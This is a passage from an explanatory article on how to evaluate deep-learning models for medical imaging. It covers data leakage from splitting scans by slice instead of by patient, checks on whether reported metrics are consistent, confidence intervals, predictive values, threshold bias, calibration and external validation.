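| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| MobileNet | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

With the slice-level split, a three-layer network did as well as COVID-Net, a much more complex network designed for COVID-19. A near-perfect score in such a test is therefore not evidence that a new design is better. Parsarad and colleagues also plotted slices from ten randomly chosen people, with similar slices placed close together. The slices formed ten separate clusters, one for each person.

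The study has several weaknesses. The last three networks in the table performed at or near chance even with the leak, so their training had probably failed. EfficientNetB0, for instance, classified every slice as positive in one test and every slice as negative in the other. The study also reports only one result per network for each split, with no confidence interval.

Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. With the patient-level split, M1 has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 56%, so its accuracy cannot be 58%, as reported. The figures for ResNet50V2 with the slice-level split have the same problem. These errors are too small to explain a fall of nearly 40 points, but they make the exact patient-level accuracies uncertain.

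Networks can score higher than 60% on new patients. Alshazly et al. (2021), in *COVID-Nets*, used the same Brazilian dataset as Ruano and colleagues and split it by patient. Their best accuracy was 93.9% with two classes and 83.9% with three (COVID-19, other lung disease and healthy lungs). The same group had earlier reported 99.4% on a two-class version of the dataset, with the same people in the training and test sets. The networks and the images differed between the two papers, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the leak alone.

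Parsarad and colleagues list 11 earlier papers on COVID-19 imaging and classify nine of them as using slice-level splits. At least one of these classifications is doubtful, because the nine include the paper that introduced the COVID-CT dataset, and Alshazly et al. describe that dataset's official split as patient-level. Papers often describe their splits too briefly for a reader to settle such a disagreement.

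A newer CT experiment concerns segmentation, in which a network outlines diseased areas instead of giving a diagnosis. Ivchenko (2026), in *CTSCAN*, combined 10,423 slices from 89 chest scans. The data were originally split by slice, and all 89 scans had slices in both the training and the test set. Segmentation is usually scored with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect outline scores 1.

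Over three training runs, the average Dice score fell from 0.67 with the slice-level split to 0.21 when all slices of a scan stayed together. A second network's score fell from 0.71 to 0.25. For the first network, changing how the program sampled slices or calculated the penalty during training changed the score by at most 0.03 within either split. More extensive tuning helped more, but the best tuned run with scans kept together reached only 0.35, compared with 0.68 for its slice-level counterpart. The test set for the split that kept scans together held only ten scans, and all three runs used the same ten, so a different ten could have given a noticeably different score.

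### Other ways test data reach the model

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews and critiques from 17 scientific fields, which together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. They consider this number a lower bound because most of the critics had read only the papers, not the code. They divide leakage into eight types, which are applied to CT in the table's examples.

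| Type | Example in a CT study |
|---|---|
| No test set | The researchers report accuracy on the training scans |
| Preprocessing on training and test data together | They make rotated copies of every image before splitting |
| Feature selection on training and test data together | They use all patients to choose the texture measurements that best predict the disease |
| Duplicates | The same scan is in the dataset under two names |
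| Illegitimate features | The model also receives the treatment that doctors chose after the diagnosis |
| Temporal leakage | A model meant to predict future outcomes trains on later patients than those in the test set |
| Training and test data not independent | Slices of one patient are in both sets |
| Sampling bias in the test set | The researchers leave out borderline cases |

This definition of leakage is broader than most. It includes leaving out borderline cases, which inflates the score but gives the model no information about the test data. Earlier writers did not count this as leakage.

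**Augmentation before splitting.** If researchers make ten augmented versions of every image and then split the enlarged collection at random, almost every test image will have another version in the training set. Ko and colleagues avoided this by augmenting only their training images. Splitting by patient before augmentation prevents both this leak and the one from neighbouring slices.

**Feature selection.** Researchers who build models without deep learning often take thousands of measurements from each scan and keep the most useful. Among 10,000 random measurements on 100 patients, the strongest correlation with the diagnosis will be about 0.4 by chance. If the researchers select that measurement using all 100 patients, including those in the test set, the correlation will also appear in the test set and look like a real finding.

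Normalisation rescales the pixel values, for example by subtracting the average over the dataset. Including test images in that average is also leakage, though probably mild, because the average contains no diagnoses. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, similarly expect a slice-level split to do more damage than pretraining a network on unlabelled images that include the test set.

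**Choosing the model on the test set.** Suppose ten networks all have a true accuracy of 85%, and researchers test them on the same 200 independent cases. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the networks' errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would on average be about 4 points too high. Networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. Using the test set to tune the operating threshold or the rule for combining slices can raise the score further.

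A hospital may scan the same person several times, so each patient, not just each scan, must be kept in one set. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bäckström and colleagues on brain MRI in which dividing repeat scans at random, instead of by person, raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Reserving the most recent scans for testing doesn't solve the problem, because many of those patients may have earlier scans in the training set.

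Wen and colleagues also describe a leak through transfer learning. Researchers may first train a network to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, then retrain it to separate people with milder memory problems from healthy people. If the second test set includes healthy people from the first training set, the network is tested on people it was trained on.

Many groups download a dataset with its split already made, so one faulty split can affect all their papers. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) examined a collection of eye scans that had been downloaded more than 14,500 times. In one version, 92% of the official test images had a patient number that was also in the training set.

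Researchers can also make the same mistake by following common practice. A public malaria dataset contains 27,558 images of cells from about 200 patient slides. Every file name includes the slide's number, but *MalariaNet* reports that researchers usually split the cells at random.

Even a correct public test set becomes less reliable with use. Groups compare their scores with earlier ones and are more likely to publish if theirs are higher, so the field selects models on the test set much as a single group might. Organisers of modelling competitions prevent this by withholding the test data from participants until the end.

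### How much a leak adds, and when it adds little

Researchers have measured the effect of splitting by image instead of by patient in several kinds of scan. Tampu and colleagues used optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images tissue with light. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) compared the two splits on 3,064 MRI slices showing three types of brain tumour, and matched the size and mix of tumours in each part of the data. The table also includes results for one network on each of two Yagis datasets, and COVID-Net's result from Isfahan. Its last column gives the share of the network's errors that the leak removed, which is r in the formula above.

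| Images and task | People | Accuracy, patient-level | Accuracy, image-level | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, COVID-19 | 334 | 60% | 99% | 39 | 98% |
| Brain MRI, Parkinson's disease | 34 | 51.4% | 92.6% | 41 | 85% |
| Brain MRI, Alzheimer's disease | 200 | 68.9% | 99.0% | 30 | 97% |
| Retinal OCT, three classes | 45 | 60.3% | 89.9% | 30 | 75% |
| Retinal OCT, four classes | 5,319 | 66.9% | 77.0% | 10 | 31% |
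| Breast OCT, cancer | 45 | 93.5% | 97.8% | 4 | 66% |
| Brain MRI, tumour type | 233 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4 | 70% |

The gap was small for breast cancer and brain tumours mainly because the networks made few errors on new patients, so the leak had few to remove. It removed about two thirds of them, not much less than the three quarters it removed in the smaller retinal dataset, where the gap was 30 points. A small gap may therefore mean only that the task was easy.

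A slice-level split can inflate accuracy more when the dataset is small. When Yagis and colleagues cut their Alzheimer's data from 200 people to 34, accuracy with a patient-level split fell to between 54% and 57%. With a slice-level split, two of the three networks rose from 94% and 97% to about 99%, and the third stayed at 99%. The gap between the two splits grew from about 30 percentage points to more than 40. A near-perfect result is therefore most suspect in a study with few patients. Yagis and colleagues note that their networks fitted the training data too closely, and that better training might have narrowed the gap.

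The leak is also weaker when a patient's images have less in common. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, studied photographs of the retina, one of each eye. Allowing a patient's two eyes to fall in different sets raised the AUC by only 1.2 percentage points. For each test picture, the training set contained at most one picture of the same patient, and it showed the other eye. In over 40% of patients with a disease, only one eye had it, so recognising the patient would often have suggested the wrong answer.

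A model that learns less from the training images has less chance to memorise patients. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026), two simple classifiers used features from a pretrained network with fixed weights. On images of blood cells from 73 people, a random split raised their AUCs from 0.88 to 0.92. Albzour expects a larger effect when the whole network is fine-tuned on the images, but did not test this.

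It is harder to establish what the networks recognise. Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and replaced some of the training slices with either other slices from the test patients or slices from different people with the same type of tumour. Slices from the test patients raised one network's accuracy by 5.9 points more than slices from different people did in one part of the data, but by only 0.2 points more in another. Including slices from more of the test patients did not consistently increase the benefit. Slices from one person can share anatomy, a scanner and a tumour position, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these.

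Leakage does not explain every implausible result. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes an attempt to repeat a study of functional brain MRI that had reported accuracies of up to 99.99%. The researchers came much closer to the original results when they split the data by slice instead of by person, but their median accuracy was still only 84%, so something else must have contributed to the original figures.

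Patient overlap is not a fault when a study's claims are about data with the same dependence between training and test cases, an exception that Kapoor and Narayanan make. A hospital could, for example, build a model to read follow-up scans of patients whose earlier scans were used to train it. But a diagnostic model for people arriving with a suspected infection has to work on patients who were not in its training data.

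### How to split the data and check the split

Researchers should assign each patient to a set before they export slices, augment images, select features or calculate averages for normalisation. All of a patient's scans, including those from other visits, go into the same set. The researchers also need to check that nobody has more than one identification number. In the brain tumour data, some of the 233 numbers differ only in a final letter, and if those belong to the same people, there are only 209 patients. Li and Oluwadare could not determine whether they do without the original hospital files. If a public collection contains groups of look-alike images from one source, as COVID-CT does, the researchers should keep each group in the same set.

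Choices about the model should depend only on the training and validation patients. For example, *Improving Liver Disease Diagnosis with SNNDeep* (2025), a study of liver CT, randomly assigned about 60% of patients to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, and repeated this five times. It used the validation patients to choose the model, the threshold and the rule for combining slices, then applied these choices unchanged to the test patients.

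When a study has too few patients for separate training, validation and test sets, nested cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researchers divide the patients into, say, five groups and hold out each group in turn as a test set. Within the other four groups, they run a second round of cross-validation to choose the settings. Each patient is used for testing once, with settings chosen using only other patients' data.

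Researchers should not use the test set until they have finished the model. Wen and colleagues left theirs untouched until the end of peer review, so that reviewers' requests could not lead them to adjust the model to the test results. A stricter safeguard is to have someone outside the group hold the test data.

If a study lists the anonymous patient codes in each set, with the number of slices for each patient, others can check the split in minutes. Such a list would have shown that all 89 scans in Ivchenko's data were originally in both sets. Few papers make this check possible. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* reports that only four of 16 publications on dental X-rays confirmed a patient-level split, and advises reviewers to treat an unstated split level as a red flag.

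When a dataset has no patient codes, image matching can find some of the overlap. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, searched public brain tumour datasets by shrinking each image to 64 by 64 pixels and calculating the correlation between every test image and every training image. For pixel values xᵢ and yᵢ with averages x̄ and ȳ, this is

ρ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

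Changing the brightness or contrast of a whole image leaves the correlation ρ the same, and recompressing the image has little effect. In the most widely used dataset, 460 of 1,600 test images matched a training image with ρ of at least 0.98. Raising the threshold to 0.995 still left 432, which suggests that most of the matches were real copies.

A more common method, the perceptual hash, reduces each image to a short code for its pattern of light and dark. In a set of chest X-rays that contained no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates, because X-rays of different chests have similar patterns. Chest CT slices may cause the same problem, so anyone using a matching method should first try it on scans known to come from different people.

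Removing duplicate images is not enough to keep the same patients from appearing in both the training and test sets. When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 copies from the test set, their networks' average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. By matching images to an earlier release that included patient numbers, they found that 95.5% of the test images they could trace came from patients who also had images in the training set. Most of these test images were different slices from those in the training set, so a search for copies would not find them.

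The random-label experiment can also check the whole procedure, including feature selection and tuning. Researchers give each patient a random diagnosis, repeat every step and score the model against the same random diagnoses. With two equally common labels, the average score over many repetitions should be close to 50%, and a clearly higher figure means information is leaking somewhere. Tampu and colleagues tried a variant, training on random labels but scoring against the true ones. This did not clearly reveal even the split with 92% overlap, probably because memorising false labels does not help a network predict the true ones.

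## Checking the metrics, thresholds and sample sizes

A study with suitable patients and a clean split can still present its results so that they look better, or more certain, than they are. A reader can find many of these problems by using a calculator to check the numbers in the paper.

### Whether the figures can all be true

Accuracy has to lie between sensitivity and specificity because it is their weighted average. If a share π of the test cases has the disease,

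accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

Parsarad and colleagues report an accuracy of 84%, a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 76% for ResNet50V2 with a slice-level split. These figures break the rule that accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, whatever the mix of positive and negative cases.

Rearranging the formula gives a stricter check, because it shows what share of diseased cases the three figures imply:

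π = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity).

In the same table, VGG16 has an accuracy of 84%, a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 87%. The accuracy lies between the other two, but the three figures are consistent only if about 6% of the test slices were positive. But EfficientNetB0 classified every slice as positive in the slice-level test and was right 52% of the time, so about half of the slices must have been positive. The row for EfficientNetB3 with a patient-level split gives a sensitivity of 40% and a precision (the share of positive results that are correct) of zero. A network with zero precision has found no diseased cases, so its sensitivity must also be zero.

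The formula can sometimes recover the correct accuracy. Altaf and colleagues wrongly credit Ardakani's network with 100% accuracy, alongside a sensitivity of 98.04% and a specificity of 100%. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, that sensitivity and specificity give an accuracy of 99.02%, the figure in the original paper.

The implied share of positives can also expose a leak. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) examined a study that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the womb. The dataset had 38 positive and 262 negative recordings, so 13% were positive. The study reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33%, which imply that 48% were positive. Its researchers had generated synthetic recordings to bring the positives up to 244, which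 is 48% of the new total of 506.

The study had averaged its scores over five folds, which makes the simple formula only approximate. Fazekas and Kovács therefore tried all 918 ways of distributing the original recordings among the folds. None could produce the reported scores, but a test that included the synthetic recordings could. Synthetic recordings closely resemble the real ones they are made from, so creating them before the split leaks test data, just as augmenting images too early does.

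*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes a free program that automates these checks. For a single test set, the program searches for any combination of true positives and true negatives that gives the published figures after rounding. In one example, a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81 and an F1 score (another summary measure) of 0.4894 on a test set of 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. A combination of 81 true positives and 850 true negatives produces these figures. If the reported accuracy were 0.8474, no combination would fit.

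Fazekas and Kovács applied the method to ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions, seven of which gave enough detail to check. Two had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that might be typing errors. The scores in the other two did not fit the tests the papers described. One of them used an unusual weighted average that made its "sensitivity" the same as its accuracy. In an earlier analysis of 100 papers on tracing blood vessels in photographs of the retina, about 30% of the scores fitted neither of the two plausible ways of counting pixels.

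A mismatch proves that the scores or the description of the test is wrong, but the cause could be a typing error or something much worse. Consistent figures are weak evidence that a study is sound, since a leaky split produces them too.

### How far chance can move a result

A model that classifies 39 of 40 patients correctly has an accuracy of 97.5%, but it might have got 36 or 40 right in a different group of 40. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. The simplest formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 92.7% to 102.3% here, which includes impossible values. Wilson's formula avoids this:

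[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 39 correct results out of 40, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is 87% to 99.6%, so the model could be wrong about one patient in eight.

The confidence interval for sensitivity is calculated only from the diseased patients, who are often few. Chen and colleagues gave no interval for their internal-test sensitivity of 100%, which came from 11 out of 11 patients and has an interval of 74% to 100%. They also gave none for their per-patient accuracy of 95.24% (interval 84% to 99%) or for the specificity in their 27 consecutive patients, which was 9 out of 11, or 82% (interval 52% to 95%).

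André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested the common ways of calculating intervals. They took the results of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks and fitted a smooth distribution to each set of results. From each distribution they drew 10,000 artificial test sets and counted how often the interval contained the known true value. They did the same for segmentation.

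For accuracy measured on only ten cases, Wilson's intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The bootstrap calculates an interval from the spread of results when cases are redrawn from the test set thousands of times. Intervals from two versions of it contained the true value 91% and 88% of the time. The difference between the methods mattered only below about 25 cases. In classification, an interval 10 percentage points wide typically required about 250 cases. For the AUC, even 1,000 cases were typically too few for an interval 5 points wide.

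The bootstrap shows no uncertainty around a perfect score. If a model makes no mistakes on the test set, it makes none on every bootstrap resample, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For 40 correct out of 40, Wilson's 95% interval runs from 91% to 100%.

### Counting patients instead of slices

These formulas assume that the test cases are independent. André and colleagues warn that using several images per patient will generally make an interval too narrow, but they leave the size of the effect to a separate study.

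A standard formula from survey statistics gives an estimate. Suppose each patient contributes m slices, and ρ is the correlation between the model being right on one slice and being right on another slice of the same patient. The variance of the measured accuracy is then larger than it would be with independent slices by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a study has 40 patients with 260 slices each, about the average in the Isfahan dataset, and a correlation of 0.5 within patients. The design effect is 1 + 259 × 0.5 = 130.5, so the 10,400 slices carry as much information as 10,400 / 130.5, or about 80, independent ones. The confidence interval for an accuracy of 97.5% is 97.2% to 97.8% with a sample size of 10,400, but 91% to 99% with the effective sample size of 80.

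The result depends heavily on the correlation ρ, which researchers can estimate from their own data but a reader usually has to guess. If ρ were 0.1, the same slices would be equivalent to 387 independent ones, and if it were 1, they would be equivalent to 40. For any ρ, the effective number can't exceed the number of patients divided by ρ, however many slices each patient has, so thinner slices add very little to it.

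Chen and colleagues reported a per-image accuracy of 98.85% on 10,005 test images of 42 patients. The percentages in the paper imply that the model was right on 600 of 636 positive images and 9,290 of 9,369 negative ones. If the images were independent, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy would be 98.6% to 99.0%. If results for images of the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the test set would provide as much information as at most 84 independent images, and the interval would widen to about 94% to 99.8%.

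The paper contains evidence that the errors do cluster within patients. The system needed three positive slices in a row to flag a patient, and it flagged two of the 31 controls. The model gave false alarms on 79 of the 9,369 control slices. If these had been scattered at random, the chance of three in a row anywhere in the control scans would have been less than 1%.

The mix of images also makes 98.85% less impressive. The positive images included only slices in which radiologists had found lesions, leaving out 3,746 other slices from the infected patients. Controls supplied 93.6% of the remaining images, so a program that called every image negative would have been 93.6% accurate.

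Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting one result per patient and calculating the confidence interval from the number of patients. If they need a result per slice, they can calculate the interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole patients, each with all their slices.

### What a positive result means

A doctor with a positive result wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This probability is the positive predictive value, another name for precision, and it depends on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the disease:

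positive predictive value = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)].

The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. The table shows the positive and negative predictive values for a model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Prevalence | Positive results that are correct | Negative results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
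| 20% | 83% | 98.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 16% | 99.9% |

At 5% prevalence, 100 of 2,000 patients have the disease and the model detects 95 of them. It also gives false alarms for 5% of the other 1,900, or 95 people.

Many studies have about as many diseased patients as controls, so their predictive values apply to a prevalence that few clinics see. Chen and colleagues tested their model on 50 infected and 50 normal people from a second hospital. It flagged 49 of the infected people and three of the normal ones, and the paper reports a positive predictive value of 94.23%. At 5% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 46%.

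Even the 46% is very uncertain. With 47 of the 50 controls classified correctly, the specificity has an interval of 84% to 98%, which corresponds to a positive predictive value of 24% to 71%. The calculation also assumes the same specificity in patients with other lung diseases, which is optimistic because all the controls were normal.

### Thresholds and networks chosen on the test data

Researchers often try many operating thresholds on the test data and keep the one with the highest Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The chosen threshold partly reflects chance features of those patients, so sensitivity and specificity measured on the same data overstate the model's accuracy. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) simulated a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. Both appeared to be about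 90% in studies of 40 patients and 86% in studies of 200 patients.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues found the same effect in real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024). They treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as a complete population and drew 1,000 artificial studies from it at each sample size. Choosing the best threshold in each study overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000. Specificity stayed within one point of the true value. Sensitivity was probably affected more because only 10% of the participants had major depression, so a study of 100 had about ten cases.

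Choosing a threshold and testing it on the same people biases the result, whether the data come from questionnaires or CT scans. Choosing the threshold on the validation patients avoids this bias.

Reporting the best of many networks also tends to overstate accuracy. The 14 networks that Altaf and colleagues retested with the file-name split had an average accuracy of 72.1%, and the best, DenseNet-201, reached 75.9%. If all 14 had the same true accuracy and made independent errors on the 746 images, we would expect the best to score about 2.8 points above the average by chance. DenseNet-201 was 3.8 points above, so much of its lead could be luck. This estimate is rough because neither the networks' mistakes nor the images are independent.

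The rankings also changed a great deal between the two splits. GoogLeNet fell from fifth of the 14 networks in Pham's original test to last in the new one, while Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from second-last to third. DenseNet-201 came first in both, but in Pham's test it led by only 0.23 points. A study that tries many networks on a small dataset is therefore a poor guide to which one a hospital should choose.

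Researchers can also measure this bias with the random-label experiment, by training every candidate network on the shuffled diagnoses and seeing how far the best score rises above chance. Boulesteix and Strobl ran 124 variants of classifiers on gene-activity data, including versions of the data with shuffled labels (*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, 2009). Varma and Simon ran a similar experiment on the tuning of settings, using artificial data in which the two classes did not differ (*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, 2006).

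### Claims that a new network is better

Papers that introduce a network usually compare it with older ones and print the highest score in bold. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation, from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested the difference for statistical significance. In classification, the median lead over the second-best method was one percentage point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

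For papers that reported enough detail, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the top-ranked one. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the top-ranked method scored higher. It was above 5% in 86% of 43 classification papers and 53% of 131 segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers.

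The calculation for classification depends on the images that only one of the two networks gets right. Suppose network A classifies 86% of 500 images correctly and network B 85%, a lead of five images. If A alone got 15 images right and B alone got 10, the probability that B is at least as good is about 16%. If those numbers were 75 and 70, the probability would be about 34% with the same lead, because a lead of five is more likely to arise by chance among 145 disagreements than among 25.

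Papers rarely report these numbers, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume them. They took 67% as the share of images that both networks get right, the median in their own experiments with five networks and 12 tasks. That share is too low to be possible when both networks are accurate. For example, networks with accuracies of 86% and 85% must both be right on at least 71% of the images. In such cases they used the nearest possible value, here 71%, which implies that the networks never misclassify the same image.

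Real networks tend to misclassify the same images, so this assumption probably makes some of the probabilities too high. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with a share of 83%, which corresponds to the 15 and 10 images above. The probability in that case, 16%, is still well over 5%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a one-point lead on 500 images is weak evidence under either assumption. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that a convincing one-point lead would require a test set at least eight times larger, or about 4,000 images. The test set would need to be larger still if it included several images from each patient.

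More than half of the 347 papers gave no measure of uncertainty. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, found confidence intervals in only one of the 221 segmentation papers. Many papers gave a standard deviation instead, but none of those on classification calculated it on an independent test set. Most of these standard deviations described the variation between cross-validation folds or training runs, which does not show how much the result would change with new patients.

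Clinical journals may be stricter about statistics than MICCAI, whose papers are mostly about new methods, but the COVID-19 reviews found the same omission in most of the deep-learning papers they assessed. André and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI devices for approval.

### Calibration and net benefit

Many networks produce a probability, and a doctor may take it literally. If a network is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a probability of 20% have the disease. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every probability were halved.

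The expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. To calculate it, researchers group patients with similar predicted probabilities, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency of disease in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a network gives 100 patients a 90% probability of disease, and 70 of them have it. It gives another 100 patients a 10% probability, and 10 have it. The gaps are 20 percentage points and zero, so the error is 10 points. Christodoulou and colleagues found that only 3.3% of the MICCAI classification papers reported this measure.

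A model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the disease will usually give probabilities that are too high for a clinic where the disease is rare. If the clinic and the training data differ only in prevalence, researchers can correct a probability by converting it to odds, multiplying by the odds of disease in the clinic and dividing by the odds in the training data. For example, a probability of 80% is odds of 4. In a clinic with 5% prevalence the odds of disease are 0.05/0.95, and in the training data they are 1, so the corrected odds are 0.21 and the corrected probability is 17%.

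Even an accurate and well-calibrated model may not help a doctor decide anything. Net benefit measures whether it does. Let t be the lowest probability of disease at which the doctor would act, for example by isolating the patient. A doctor who would act at 10% is in effect willing to isolate nine uninfected people for the sake of one infected person, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive. For n patients,

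net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

The table applies this to the model with 95% sensitivity and specificity at 5% prevalence. It compares the model's net benefit per 1,000 patients with that of isolating everyone, which needs no scan.

| Doctor would act at a probability of | Using the model | Isolating everyone | Isolating no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47.5 | 49.0 | 0 |
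| 10% | 42.2 | −55.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −900 | 0 |

The model is better than isolating no one only if its positive predictive value is greater than t, and better than isolating everyone only if the share of negative results that are wrong is less than t. In this example, it is useful when t is between 0.3% and 50%. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of t. The positives and negatives are usually recalculated at each value from the model's probabilities, so those probabilities need to be well calibrated.

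The Youden index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, although a missed infection on a cancer ward may do far more harm than an unnecessary day in isolation. For a model meant to support a decision, researchers should choose the operating threshold with that decision in mind.

### Which measures to report

André and colleagues advise choosing a measure for its clinical relevance and then checking how many cases it needs. Accuracy appeared in 72% of the MICCAI classification papers, sensitivity in 35% and specificity in only 16%. A doctor can't use accuracy alone to tell how many infections a model misses or to calculate a predictive value for another hospital.

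When one class is much larger than the other, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) is harder to inflate than plain accuracy. In Chen's per-image test, calling every image negative would have given 93.6% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Similarly, for models with several diagnoses, averaging the scores for each disease gives a rare disease as much weight as a common one, whereas pooling all the cases can hide a complete failure on the rare one.

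In tests by André and colleagues, balanced accuracy needed about three times as many cases as plain accuracy for a reliable confidence interval. Across different measures, they found that the most dependable method was the percentile bootstrap, which resamples the cases many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. SciPy, a widely used Python library, defaults to a different version of the bootstrap, which failed badly for medians.

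The most useful results a paper can report are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, counted by patient at a threshold fixed before the test. From these four numbers, a reader can calculate the sensitivity and specificity with their confidence intervals, and the predictive values at any prevalence. Calculating calibration and the AUC requires individual scores, so the researchers have to report those measures or publish each patient's score and true diagnosis.

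## Testing the model on patients from other hospitals

A model can pass every check described so far and still work only at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Other hospitals have different scanners, patients and ways of working. When COVID-19 studies tested models at other hospitals, the results ranged from models that lost almost no accuracy to models that did no better than guessing.

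### What counts as an external test

An internal test uses patients from the same source as the training patients, so the hospital, period and mix of patients match (*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*). An external test uses patients from a different source. Papers often call both "validation", a problem that Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) address in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*.

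*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external tests of any kind in only 18.8% of studies. These tests also vary in strength, and the review recommends that researchers state whether they used another edition of the same dataset, a second public dataset or patients from several hospitals.

Some test sets that appear external share images with the training set. COVIDNet-CT-2A, a composite dataset of 194,922 images from 4,501 patients, includes positive images from a public Moscow collection and negative ones from COVID-CT. A network trained on it and then tested on either of those sources would be tested on some of its own training images. In *Factors determining generalization in deep learning models for scoring COVID-CT images*, Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) removed the shared images before comparing the datasets.

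Large pretrained models make it harder to check that the test scans are new to the model. The image network in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026) was trained on 266,227 CT volumes from 56 public datasets, including every volume of Merlin, one of the paper's three benchmarks. Its Merlin results therefore come from scans already used in training. That training did not use the scans' reports, so the leak is milder than if it had included the diagnoses.

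A strict external test uses patients with and without the disease from hospitals that contributed no data to the model. The researchers also fix the model and its operating threshold before they see any results.

### Why accuracy falls at another hospital

Sometimes the model ranks patients as well as before, but its threshold no longer suits the scores. In a made-up example, a network's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for uninfected patients and on 2 for infected ones. A score above 1 counts as positive. Sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and the AUC is 0.92. If another hospital's scanner raises every score by 1, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 50%. If it lowers every score by 1, sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 98%. The AUC stays at 0.92 in both cases because the ranking doesn't change.

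*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a similar result for chest X-rays. One network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to 0.8% on an outside dataset, although its AUC for oedema there was still above 0.82. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the networks mostly kept their sensitivity and lost specificity instead. It is therefore hard to predict whether missed cases or false alarms will increase.

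Differences in scanner settings are one reason a model can do worse on patients from other hospitals. In *Development and external validation of a deep learning-based computed tomography classification system*, Kataoka, Baba and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on the same COVID-19 scans but different scans of uninfected patients. The first network's uninfected patients all came from Osaka University Hospital, while the second's came from Osaka and two public collections. At a sensitivity of 90.6%, the first network correctly classified 98% of uninfected patients from Osaka, but only 48% and 78% of those in the public collections. The second correctly classified at least 93% in all three groups. Kataoka and colleagues suspect that the public scans looked different because they were taken with less radiation. The networks' overall AUCs, 0.962 and 0.978, barely reflect the first network's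 poor results on the public collections.

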